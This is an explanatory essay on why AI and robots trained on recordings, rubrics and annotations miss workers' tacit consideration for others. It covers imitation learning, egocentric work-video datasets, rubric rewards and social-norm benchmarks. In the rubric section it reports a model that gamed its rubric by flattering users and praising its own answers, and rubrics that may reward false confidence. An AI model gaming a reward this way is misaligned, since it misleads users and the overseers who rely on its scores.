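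$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max(0,\; C_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{alt}})$$

*C*<sub>self</sub> is the first driver's own cost, which rises with slow progress, jerky movement and closeness to other cars. *C*<sub>other</sub> is the cost to the other driver, and *C*<sub>alt</sub> is what that cost would have been in a better situation, for example if the first car had not been there. The weight *λ* represents how much the first driver cares about the difference between *C*<sub>other</sub> and *C*<sub>alt</sub>.

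Suppose that merging now costs a driver 1 and raises the other driver's cost from 3 to 5, while waiting costs the first driver 5 and the other driver nothing extra. Merging has a total cost of 1 + 2*λ*, so the driver should wait if *λ* is greater than 2.

Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes that cameras on buildings recorded on a Californian motorway. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of them, both with and without the courtesy term, and used the results to predict the other 53. With the courtesy term, the predicted paths were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. A year later, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues estimated how selfish or generous each driver was, which reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%.

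The recordings therefore contained evidence of consideration for others, but the algorithm found it only because the researchers had suggested that drivers might care about inconvenience and had written a formula for it. They then used the recordings to estimate its weight. The method would have missed an equally real concern that nobody had thought of. Sun and colleagues also doubt that a self-driving car should adopt the same weight as human drivers, since people may be less considerate than we would like the car to be.

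### Copying the wrong cause

Imitation learning can go wrong even if a recording includes everything the worker saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A system trained on video of the dashboard and the road can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the system drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so nothing prompts it to brake for a pedestrian. If the developers cover the dashboard during training, the system has to predict braking from the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

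De Haan and colleagues trained systems to imitate demonstrations of computer games, including Pong. In one version, the screen showed a number indicating the demonstrator's previous move, which was a good clue to the next one because moves often repeat. In Pong, a system that could see the number predicted moves in recordings held back from training better than a system that couldn't, but it played worse. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A system with information about the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

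Developers often test a system by checking whether it predicts recordings left out of its training. In both of these cases, the worse system scored better on this test.

Researchers have since found the problem in several forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes systems that repeat their previous action instead of responding to the scene. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), reports that similar confusion occurs when systems learn from people's choices between two performances, even when they have many such choices to learn from. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl instead of the cup, and then reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl.

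A robot trained on recordings of a hospital cleaner could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose she never mops beside a sleeping patient, and every sleeping patient in the recordings has the lights off. The robot could learn to wait when the lights are off. It would then mop beside a patient who had fallen asleep with the lamp on, and wait outside empty dark rooms.

More varied recordings help because they break up accidental pairings such as the cup and the bowl. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a large collection of first-person work videos, cites an experiment in which robots learned to pour water. The robots' score in unfamiliar settings rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen. But variety helps less when a pairing holds almost everywhere. Hospitals worldwide turn the lights off at night, so footage from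 a thousand wards might still not show whether the cleaner was responding to the patient or to the dark.

De Haan and colleagues dealt with this by experiment. With *n* features that might matter, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of real causes, or 1,024 for ten features. They trained a system that could act on any combination, then either tried out different combinations in the game or asked an expert what to do in situations where the combinations led to different actions. The cleaner could settle the matter by saying whether she would wait if the patient was asleep with the lamp on. Trial and error would be a poor alternative on a ward, because the robot would have to risk waking patients.

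*GABRIL* (2025) describes another approach, which trains on a record of where the demonstrator looked. If the cleaner glances at the bed before she stops, her glance strongly hints that the patient matters. This works best for things a person can see, so it would not have helped much with Sally, who checked the milk by smell.

### Cameras on workers' heads

Robot developers want millions of hours of first-person video, which is much cheaper to collect than recordings of people operating robots. Companies get it from factories, paid volunteers and staged homes.

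NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where three men handed out cameras on the factory floor. Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month there, wore one on her head while she packed aprons. It was the third time the factory had told her to wear a camera. She said nobody had told her anything about the footage, and she learned from NPR's reporter that it was for training robots to take over the job.

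In the same town, a company called Objectways has fitted out a floor as a three-bedroom house, with a kitchen where a woman films herself chopping onions. In another room, young men hold robot claws and screw lids on and off bottles, repeating the task about 100 times. The company also pays Americans to film their own housework, partly because their kitchens differ. Many Indians eat from steel plates, and a robot that learned to grip those could smash an American's ceramic plate.

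Other firms recruit gig workers. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports that the start-up Memories.ai pays people to film tasks such as preparing food and stocking shelves, and that it collected more than a million hours of first-person video in the first month of testing its platform. Its customers increasingly ask for footage of more kinds of workplaces and tasks, and for footage from wrist cameras that shows the exact moment a hand touches an object.

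China also has a large industry of this kind. According to Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, China is mobilising large populations to collect data for robots. In 2025 Reuters described a site in suburban Shanghai where people guided humanoid robots through jobs such as folding a T-shirt and making a sandwich, for 17 hours a day. The online retailer JD has published *EgoLive* (2026), 1,680 hours of video that recruits filmed in home services, shops and pharmacies.

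A staged kitchen is useful for learning to chop onions, but it gives a worker few occasions to take other people into account, because nobody there is ill, in a hurry or asleep in the next room. Raw footage from real workplaces has more of these occasions, but developers then edit it.

### What the editing removes

Amirian and colleagues collected 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people who filmed their own work with phones on their heads. The work includes hotel cleaning, commercial laundry and restaurant service. Automatic filters kept only the parts in which the worker's hands were doing the named task and cut every long stretch without hands in view. They also removed children, other people's faces, private documents, sound, and care tasks performed on another person.

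For *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 hours of video from employees in 11 countries during their normal paid shifts. Annotators cut idle time and walking between work points, and kept only work that used both hands. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that idle moments and one-handed work are underrepresented. The video has no sound, and software blurs faces. Half of the clips last less than 18 seconds. The clips in *EgoLive* are longer, at one to three minutes, but each shows a single continuous manual activity, which software divides into steps according to which objects the hands touch.

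Applying the rules of the first two collections to cases from the field studies gives an idea of what would survive.

| What the worker did | Amirian and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Folded bathrobes quickly and perfectly | Kept | Kept |
| Smelled the milk while putting groceries away | Probably kept | Kept only if both hands were busy |
| Stopped mopping so that a patient could walk | Cut, because the hands were not on the task | Cut as idle time |
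| Cleaned a clean room while a father watched | Cut where the father's face appears | Cleaning kept, with his face blurred and no sound |
| Calmed a resident at mealtime by asking about her son | Cut as care of another person | Feeding kept if it took both hands, without the question |

The recordings preserve the bathrobe example best because the skill is in the hands. They may preserve the movement in the milk example, but the camera doesn't record the smell. In the other three cases, the editing removes either the worker's response or the person she was responding to. A larger collection would not make up for this because the same filters apply to every recording.

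In the first collection, software also sorted each clip into one of 18 skill groups. "Cleaning & Sanitation" has 1,166 hours, while "Human Interaction & Handoffs" has 0.1 hours. The second figure understates the human interaction in the footage, because each clip gets only one label and 415 hours come from salons, barbers and nail bars, where a customer is usually present. But without the customer's face or voice, it would be hard to learn how a hairdresser notices that someone dislikes the haircut.

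Developers have sensible reasons for these cuts. Public datasets shouldn't include patients who haven't agreed to appear in them, or customers' bank cards. Filtering can also make robots work better. Amirian and colleagues describe a study that added everyday first-person video to a robot's training. The robot performed worse with the unfiltered video than with robot data alone. When the developers kept only the steady clips with a visible hand, about a quarter of the hours, it performed slightly better. That filter would remove video of someone waiting beside a walking patient, but such video wouldn't have improved the robot's score anyway, because the tests measured how well it handled objects.

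The quality measures for these collections have a similar bias. Amirian and colleagues report that workers were on task for 96.9% of the footage, and Hughes and colleagues report the error in their estimates of finger positions, in millimetres. Studies of the finished robots mostly count completed tasks, such as whether the water ended up in the glass. A worker who stops at the right moment lowers the on-task percentage and does not improve the other measures.

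Cleaning also looks easy on these terms. Hughes and colleagues rate 129 of their 152 cleaning tasks as "easy", meaning that they have a single step and need no training. They rate only four as "hard", compared with 126 of 191 machine-sewing tasks. These ratings may compare hand movements fairly, but they don't capture the hardest part of Luke's second cleaning, which was deciding to do it.

Selecting demonstrations for consistency can also remove judgment. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots learned better from 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator than from 300 by six operators of varying skill. Another study they cite links inconsistent actions in the same situation to worse results. But if the camera shows the till and not the queue, a shop clerk who adapts to the queue looks inconsistent, and a developer may discard her demonstrations in favour of those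 from a clerk who treats everybody the same way.

### Knowing about the camera

People behave differently when somebody is watching. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported that staff at a Canadian hospital used hand-gel dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. That change is desirable, but a porter who has been told not to chat with patients may also go quiet in front of a camera, and Charlayne, when filmed, would have had a reason to vacuum the lounge while the family slept. If workers follow the written rules more closely on camera, the footage will resemble the job description more than their usual work, as aides' care records do.

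How much this happens in robot training data is unknown, because none of the dataset papers compares filmed work with unfilmed work. It probably depends on how the filming is arranged. Half of the people in Amirian and colleagues' collection recorded about 21 minutes or less, a short enough time that they could behave carefully throughout. Hughes and colleagues filmed during shifts of six to twelve hours, when people may forget about the camera. Their workers signed consent forms and received extra pay. The researchers also promised never to use the footage to judge individual performance, though a worker might not believe that promise if her employer distributes the cameras.

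Keeping the purpose secret does not solve the problem, because workers who are filmed without explanation may assume that a supervisor is checking on them and work accordingly. If they know they are training their replacements, they have a different reason to hold back, since their best shortcuts may make them hard to replace. They are nevertheless entitled to know. Fair pay and protection from discipline would probably improve the footage more than secrecy, though nobody has tested this.

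### What different recordings would change

Many of these omissions come from choices about data that developers could change. A fixed camera in a ward or shop could show the people around the worker, as the cameras above the Californian motorway did. Volunteers or actors could play patients and agree to have their faces and voices included. Developers could also ask workers to watch their own footage and explain why they stopped, which would provide the information missing from the brake-light experiments.

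The easiest improvement would be to describe what has been cut. The catalogue for Amirian and colleagues' collection gives each clip's position in the original recording, so a developer can see that four minutes are missing, but not whether the worker was resting, waiting for someone or talking to a customer. A short note could explain the gap without showing anybody's face.

Other limits would remain. Even complete recordings can leave a worker's goal uncertain, video does not record the temperature of Mrs. Silverman's bath, and better footage of shop clerks would still include their biases. The customer-support study avoided some of these difficulties because people stayed in charge and could reject bad suggestions, a safeguard that a cleaning robot working alone at night lacks.

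Amirian and colleagues intend their videos for early training, alongside text and images from the web, so a robot might learn from the web material that people dislike being woken. The videos are unlikely to teach it this, even after the planned expansion to 100,000 hours, because only about one of those hours will be labeled as human interaction if the present proportions hold.

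## Experiments on written rubrics and principles

A recording of someone's work rarely includes the reasons for it, but a written description can if the worker is able to put them into words. Researchers have measured how well experts do this, mostly by studying surgeons, who also teach and have good reason to be thorough.

### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and mention every step and decision. An interviewer then questioned each surgeon in detail about the procedure and used the answers to list the decisions it requires, such as how hard to push the instrument without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the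 procedure. While teaching, the most thorough surgeon had described 43% of these decisions, and the others 38% and 25%.

The surgeons also named steps without explaining how to do them. One mentioned half of the essential steps but explained how to perform only 26%. According to Sullivan and colleagues, this happens because people stop noticing the decisions in a task once practice has made it automatic.

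Questioning experts recovers some of what they leave out when they describe a task. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. On average, the experts left out 73% of the decisions on a list prepared with three other surgeons. When they later described the operation from memory, they gave 44% of all the steps, which rose to 66% after an interviewer questioned them. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, likewise found that surgeons describing a procedure unprompted omitted nearly 70% of what a novice needs.

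These figures may understate the problem. The lists contain only what at least one surgeon described under questioning, so a decision that none of them could describe doesn't count as missing. But each study had only a handful of surgeons, and a single interviewer produced the colonoscopy list.

Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure. Few employers would pay for that much analysis of how someone mops a corridor, although the method would probably work for decisions such as Mike's.

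### What the builders of expert systems counted as work

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they built *expert systems*, programs that reasoned from rules based on interviews with experts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes this "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck". Extracting the rules was slow and expensive, and the experts often couldn't state the knowledge behind their judgments.

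The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the people who built these systems and thought the interviewers were part of the problem. *Engineering Knowledge* (Forsythe, 1993) examines how the builders collected knowledge. They relied on interviews and didn't watch the experts at work, according to a summary in Roy's MIT student essay, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*. Most systems drew on a single expert, whom the builders treated as representative of the whole field.

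Another of Forsythe's articles, *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), examines what the builders of expert systems meant by "work". They counted designing and programming, but not meetings, conversations with colleagues or maintaining the laboratory's computers, although these took up much of their time. They were just as selective when they studied the experts. For example, an engineer might ask a doctor how she diagnoses an illness, but not how she gets a frightened patient to mention a symptom. Forsythe thought such omissions helped explain why expert systems failed in real situations, while the builders saw the failures as purely technical.

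The builders were well-paid professionals, so people can overlook work of this kind even in high-status jobs. They mostly left out the social and maintenance work, the parts of their own jobs that most resembled a janitor's or a receptionist's. More interviews would not have corrected this, because the interviewers would have left out the same things each time.

Roy blames the software more than the engineers' assumptions, because it accepted knowledge only as formal rules and so led them to think of knowledge as rules. Developers today can write a rubric in ordinary sentences and have a language model interpret it, which removes much of that restriction. But someone still has to decide which parts of a job the rubric should cover.

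### Programs, rubrics and examples

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 317 million judgments about 2.8 million texts and built 42 prediction tasks from them. The tasks cover seven domains: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments were all made outside the study and include editors' decisions, prizes, citations and votes on websites such as Reddit.

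For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting which texts people had preferred:

- *Programs* check things that a computer can test exactly, such as whether a software change passes its tests.
- *Programs and rubrics* together add criteria in words, such as whether a story's tension keeps the reader turning pages. A language model scores each text on each criterion.
- *A trained model* learns directly from the texts and people's choices, and can also use the scores on the criteria.

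The *articulability gap* is the part of people's shared preferences that the trained model predicts and the programs and rubrics do not. To measure it, Spangher and colleagues used the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5. For votes on Reddit stories, programs and rubrics scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. As a share of everything the trained model could predict, the gap is

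$$\frac{0.792 - 0.665}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 43\%$$

A poor rubric would also produce a gap, so the researchers estimated how well the best possible rubric would do. Four algorithms proposed criteria, and the researchers also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665. They then estimated how much the undiscovered criteria would add, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If *G* is the improvement from the last round of searching and *μ* is the share of that round's proposals that were new, further searching should add no more than about

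$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, all further rounds together would add about 0.001. This assumes that later discoveries are generally worth less than earlier ones. For the Reddit stories, the estimated ceiling was 0.668, slightly above the score already reached.

The gap could also be overstated if the trained model had learned irrelevant clues, such as what time of day people posted popular stories. Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and removed or corrected for them. To test the search, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the search found the mark. Correcting for accidental clues lowered the trained model's score on the Reddit stories by about 0.05. They estimated that correcting for any further clues would not lower it below 0.73, which is still above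 the rubric's ceiling. Using better language models as judges and combining the criteria in other ways did not close the gap either.

### Where written criteria fall short

The gap varies a great deal between kinds of text.

| What people judged | Share of predictable preference that programs and rubrics missed |
|---|---|
| Academic papers and fiction, overall | 34–39% |
| Software, depending on the task | 8–28% |
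| Mathematics, depending on the task | 8–26% |
| Jokes, by Reddit votes | About 15% |
| Fiction, by inclusion in best-of lists | None |

Even in mathematics, people who ask for help with a proof want to understand it as well as know that it is correct. On a website for mathematical questions, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, scoring at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, scored 0.65 to 0.66.

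Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be among the hardest domains to put into words, but criteria such as "uses misdirection" worked well, partly because the judge was a language model already trained on a great many jokes. That criterion is useful only to a judge that can tell good misdirection from bad, which fits Ryle's argument that applying a rule takes some competence. A rubric can therefore be short and still work well, because it relies on knowledge the judge already has.

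The gap was also larger where more people took part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Written criteria captured the largest share of the predictable preference when experts picked winners and the smallest when the public voted. For academic papers, the share was 64% for prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society. But prizes and citations also differ in other ways. A prize committee usually has criteria to follow, whereas researchers cite papers for many reasons, including that other researchers cite them.

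Two people read texts that scored much higher with the trained model than with the rubrics, and tried to work out what these texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could recognise these qualities but found them hard to describe in more detail.

### What selection by stated criteria loses

These differences affect which text a system would choose. Spangher and colleagues studied groups of texts from which people had chosen, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the trained model's top choice matched people's choices more often than the rubric's did. When the two disagreed about which academic paper would be cited more, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric. For accepted answers to mathematical questions, it was right only 1.4 times as often.

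They then had three language models write responses to the same prompts in several styles, and added human responses. The rubric-based method and the trained model each ranked all the responses. The trained model's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the rubric's ranking on average, while the rubric's top-ranked response reached only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. A response picked at random would come at about the 50th. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses unstated preferences, but not the reverse. They think this is because the trained model detects most of what the criteria measure and has also learned things the criteria can't capture.

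The asymmetry is modest. The trained model's top-ranked responses were not at the top of the rubric's ranking either, so choosing them also gave something up. For one prompt about a necromancer, the rubric ranked a scene full of dialogue and rising tension first, while the trained model ranked a quiet first-person account first. Each ranked the other's top response about tenth out of 22. No people judged these responses, and the researchers did not train a model on either ranking. Training on the rubric could increase the loss, because a model would keep adjusting its writing to the criteria, as the cleaner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model kept moving time from patients to floors. Spangher and colleagues cite a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that pursuing an incomplete objective can leave people worse off than not pursuing it at all.

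The study tested only texts, not cleaning or care work. The trained model receives the whole story, as a reader does, whereas a recording of a ward may leave out the patient. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations one by one, which is weaker evidence than identifying what the trained model has learned. The study also did not include rubrics written for it by experts in the seven domains, which might have performed better.

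Unstated preferences aren't necessarily good ones. Citations partly measure fame, and a model trained on a community's choices would learn that community's prejudices as well as its taste. Similarly, a model trained on the Chicago clerks' refund decisions would learn their racial bias.

### Training on rubrics

When developers train a language model with a rubric, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a second model checks each answer against the criteria. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version, the score is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

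$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for advice to a home care client gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous symptom, 3 for answering the question and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except warn about the symptom scores 0.5. The formula does not represent how one consideration changes the importance of another, which was McDowell's main objection to codifying kindness.

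In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, their best version did up to about 30% better than one trained on a single overall mark from a judge without a rubric. The judge for the best version saw the whole rubric but was free to weigh the criteria when giving one overall score, and this worked better than adding up points for each criterion.

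*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues, turns each user's request into a checklist. Of the methods they compared, only training with these checklists improved the model on all five tests. A checklist should work best for requests that contain their own criteria, such as a request for a vegetarian recipe under 300 words.

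HealthBench uses rubrics to score answers, so it is a favourable test for a model trained on rubrics. OpenAI built it in 2025 with 262 doctors, who wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations. Its researchers found that a language model agreed with doctors about whether an answer met a criterion roughly as well as doctors agreed with each other. That shows the marking is reliable, but even if a model marked every criterion as a doctor would, an answer that no doctor would want to send to a patient could still get a high total. Spangher and colleagues address that problem more directly by comparing rubrics with people's actual choices. In their study, the rubrics did worse than a model trained on examples.

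Models also learn to game the criteria. Zenan Huang and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) that early in training, their model opened its answers by complimenting the user and added praise for the answers themselves, which raised its scores without improving the answers. The team added a rubric to catch this behaviour.

Such fixes have side effects. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model using rubrics that included rules against opening with praise or explaining why an answer is good. The company acknowledged in its technical report that the rubrics might favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, because they also discouraged hedging. A model trained with such a rubric could learn not to say when it is unsure, as a care worker should if they don't know whether the milk is safe.

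People have trouble with written criteria too. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. They also cite research on examiners who form an overall view first and then use the official criteria to justify it. If a developer's raters work this way, the criteria they tick may not be the reasons for their verdicts.

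### Instructions to annotators

Many models learn partly from *annotators*, people who label or rank examples. Developers give annotators guidelines, usually to make their answers consistent, and the guidelines can replace their own judgment.

Paul Röttger and colleagues tested this in 2022 by asking three groups of 20 people which of 200 Twitter posts were hateful. People who followed their own beliefs hardly agreed, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose to 0.78. People given only a short definition agreed about as little as those following their own beliefs. The people with detailed guidelines were applying someone else's view of hatefulness, as the researchers had asked them to. This suits a website that wants to enforce one policy, but a developer who wanted to know what people find hateful would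 lose most of that information and could mistake the high agreement for consensus.

Another experiment suggests that people use discretion even when they have a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues asked one group factual questions about photographs and short texts, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. They gave another group a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and asked whether each case broke it. The second group found fewer violations than the first group's answers implied, by 8 to 20 percentage points depending on the material. The second group seem to have allowed for something that the factual questions didn't cover. A rubric that divides a decision into factual criteria and adds up the answers would lose that leniency, and a model trained on it would be stricter than people are. The experiment doesn't show whether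 the leniency is sensible or biased.

Asking people for reasons can change their judgment. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with expert tasters, with a correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the correlation was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had focused on qualities that were easy to put into words instead of the ones that made the jam good. The experiment had only 49 participants, and rating jam is very different from caring for patients, but an annotator who has to justify every label could make the same mistake.

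Reflection can also improve a judgment. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, then to explain how their background had influenced their ratings. One woman called the job advertisement very fair but then noticed that requiring native English speakers would exclude people who had learned English perfectly. Another approved of the advertisement's interest in women's input but did not write this down because she thought it was obvious. Collins would call what she left out relational tacit knowledge. The form caused a further difficulty when a participant criticised the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but filed her comment under "gender".

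Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that gave ratings without explaining them, so they couldn't measure how much the questions changed people's judgments. They also say that developers commonly settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote or averaging. If four annotators have never worked in a nursing home and the fifth was an aide for ten years, a majority vote can discard the only informed answer. Keeping each person's answer and a note of their reasons would preserve it, but would take more time and sacrifice some privacy.

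### Principles with reasons

Developers can also explain the purpose of a principle and leave more of the judgment to the model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution of this kind for its AI model, Claude, to replace an earlier list of separate principles. The constitution mostly gives reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants. Anthropic kept firm rules for a few cases where the stakes are especially high, and acknowledged that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify.

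The constitution argues against relying on rules everywhere partly because of what a model may learn from them. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. If Claude is trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person, it may learn more broadly that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Hospital managers who tell porters not to talk to patients run a similar risk, since a new porter could conclude that patients' feelings are not his concern.

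Another example is an instruction given without a reason. An airline might tell its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. The instruction sounds odd, but a sensible new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would politely decline if a customer asked about the weather. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret instructions in the same way. A checklist could include the ban on discussing the weather, but it couldn't list every unexplained instruction an employer might give.

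*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some experimental support for teaching reasons. The researchers used older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on situations like those in the test improved the models' scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in the test to almost nothing, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

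One would expect this pattern if the model had learned something about why the conduct was wrong, and not only which answers scored well. But besides giving reasons, the advice, documents and stories covered a wider range of situations than the narrower training, which might account for part of the improvement. The researchers also studied their own company's models and measured serious misbehaviour, which is easier to recognise than a lack of tact.

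Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of its interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training generalized and others didn't, but it suggests that developers can't yet rely on producing training that generalizes.

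The principle "Clean so that patients can rest and recover" gives a reason to stop mopping when a patient is walking in the corridor, and a model that had learned this reason might also wait outside a room where a family was saying goodbye. But however well the model had learned the principle, it would still need facts about particular people that no general principle would supply, such as how much milk mattered to Ms. Murphy.

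## Tests of what general AI models know about everyday norms

A principle such as "Clean so that patients can rest and recover" is useful only to a reader who already knows a good deal about patients. Language models have been trained on large amounts of text about patients, and on an optimistic view they have learned most of what job descriptions leave out. Developers would then not need to supply it through demonstrations or rubrics. They could tell a robot to clean the ward and rely on its common sense for the rest, as a manager does with a sensible new employee.

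### Barnett's argument

The best-known argument of this kind is about AI safety in general. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, used to tell stories about wishes to explain why it is hard to give a machine a goal. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Nate Soares borrowed another from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

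In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had weakened the worry in these stories that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down for a machine. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what users meant even when their words could be read another way. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers in place of a formula. The answers would be about as good as an ordinary person's, which he thought was all the stories had required.

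The same argument applies to job descriptions. Most people would say that a cleaner shouldn't vacuum a lounge while a family is asleep in it, and a language model will give the same answer, although no task list includes this rule.

According to Barnett, the MIRI researchers reply that they always expected AI to understand human values. In Soares's words, "the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett accepts the distinction and doesn't claim GPT-4 cares about anything, but he thinks MIRI used to treat both understanding and caring as hard problems. A year later he restated his point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. Another objection is that answers as good as an ordinary person's may be adequate as advice but not as a score for a powerful system to maximise, because the system would search for cases where the answers are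 wrong.

A robot without bad goals could still wake the family sleeping on the sofa. It might know that people dislike being woken, but vacuum anyway because it didn't connect that knowledge with the family. An AI system can fail separately at knowing a norm, noticing that it applies, and acting on it, and most tests measure only one or two of these.

### Rating everyday behaviour

Models do very well on tests that require only knowledge. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans rate 50 scenarios each, from 0 for extremely inappropriate to 9 for extremely appropriate, and asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for every scenario. Its predictions were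 off by 0.68 points on average, and none of the 555 people's own ratings came as close to the average. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came closer than at least 96% of the people.

This comparison favours the models, because they were asked to predict the average rating while people gave their own. Suppose three people rate a behaviour 4, 5 and 9. The average is 6, so a model that answers 6 is exactly right, while the people are off by 2, 1 and 3 points even though each may have reported their own view perfectly. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard, so an unusual rating is partly a mistake about what others think. They agree that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

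The models also made some of the same mistakes. People gave mumbling at the cinema an average rating of 4, perhaps because it is the most considerate way to talk during a film, but all four models rated it below 2. Three of the four rated reading in church too low, possibly because they didn't account for hymn books. When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction. A developer who uses one model to check another's judgment will therefore miss some of the errors.

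All 555 scenarios are also about how to behave as a passenger, guest or member of the public. None covers how people who work in places like buses and restrooms should behave, such as how a driver should treat a passenger who is crying.

### From sentences to scenes

Anyone who describes a situation in words has already picked out what matters in it. The description "a family is asleep in the lounge", for example, supplies the main reason not to vacuum there. Models do somewhat worse when they judge from pictures. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on five norms. The best of them, GPT-4o, was right 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% from images.

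Questions about video of real life are much harder for models. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. The best choice is to get to dry ground first, which balances the camera wearer's own safety against the duty to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best-scoring model, chose both the right action and the right reason 54% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models did particularly badly on shopping scenes. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

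Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning on 100 of the questions. Over 70% of the errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and less than a quarter from misperceiving the scene. A model might identify the mud and the companion correctly but still choose the wrong action.

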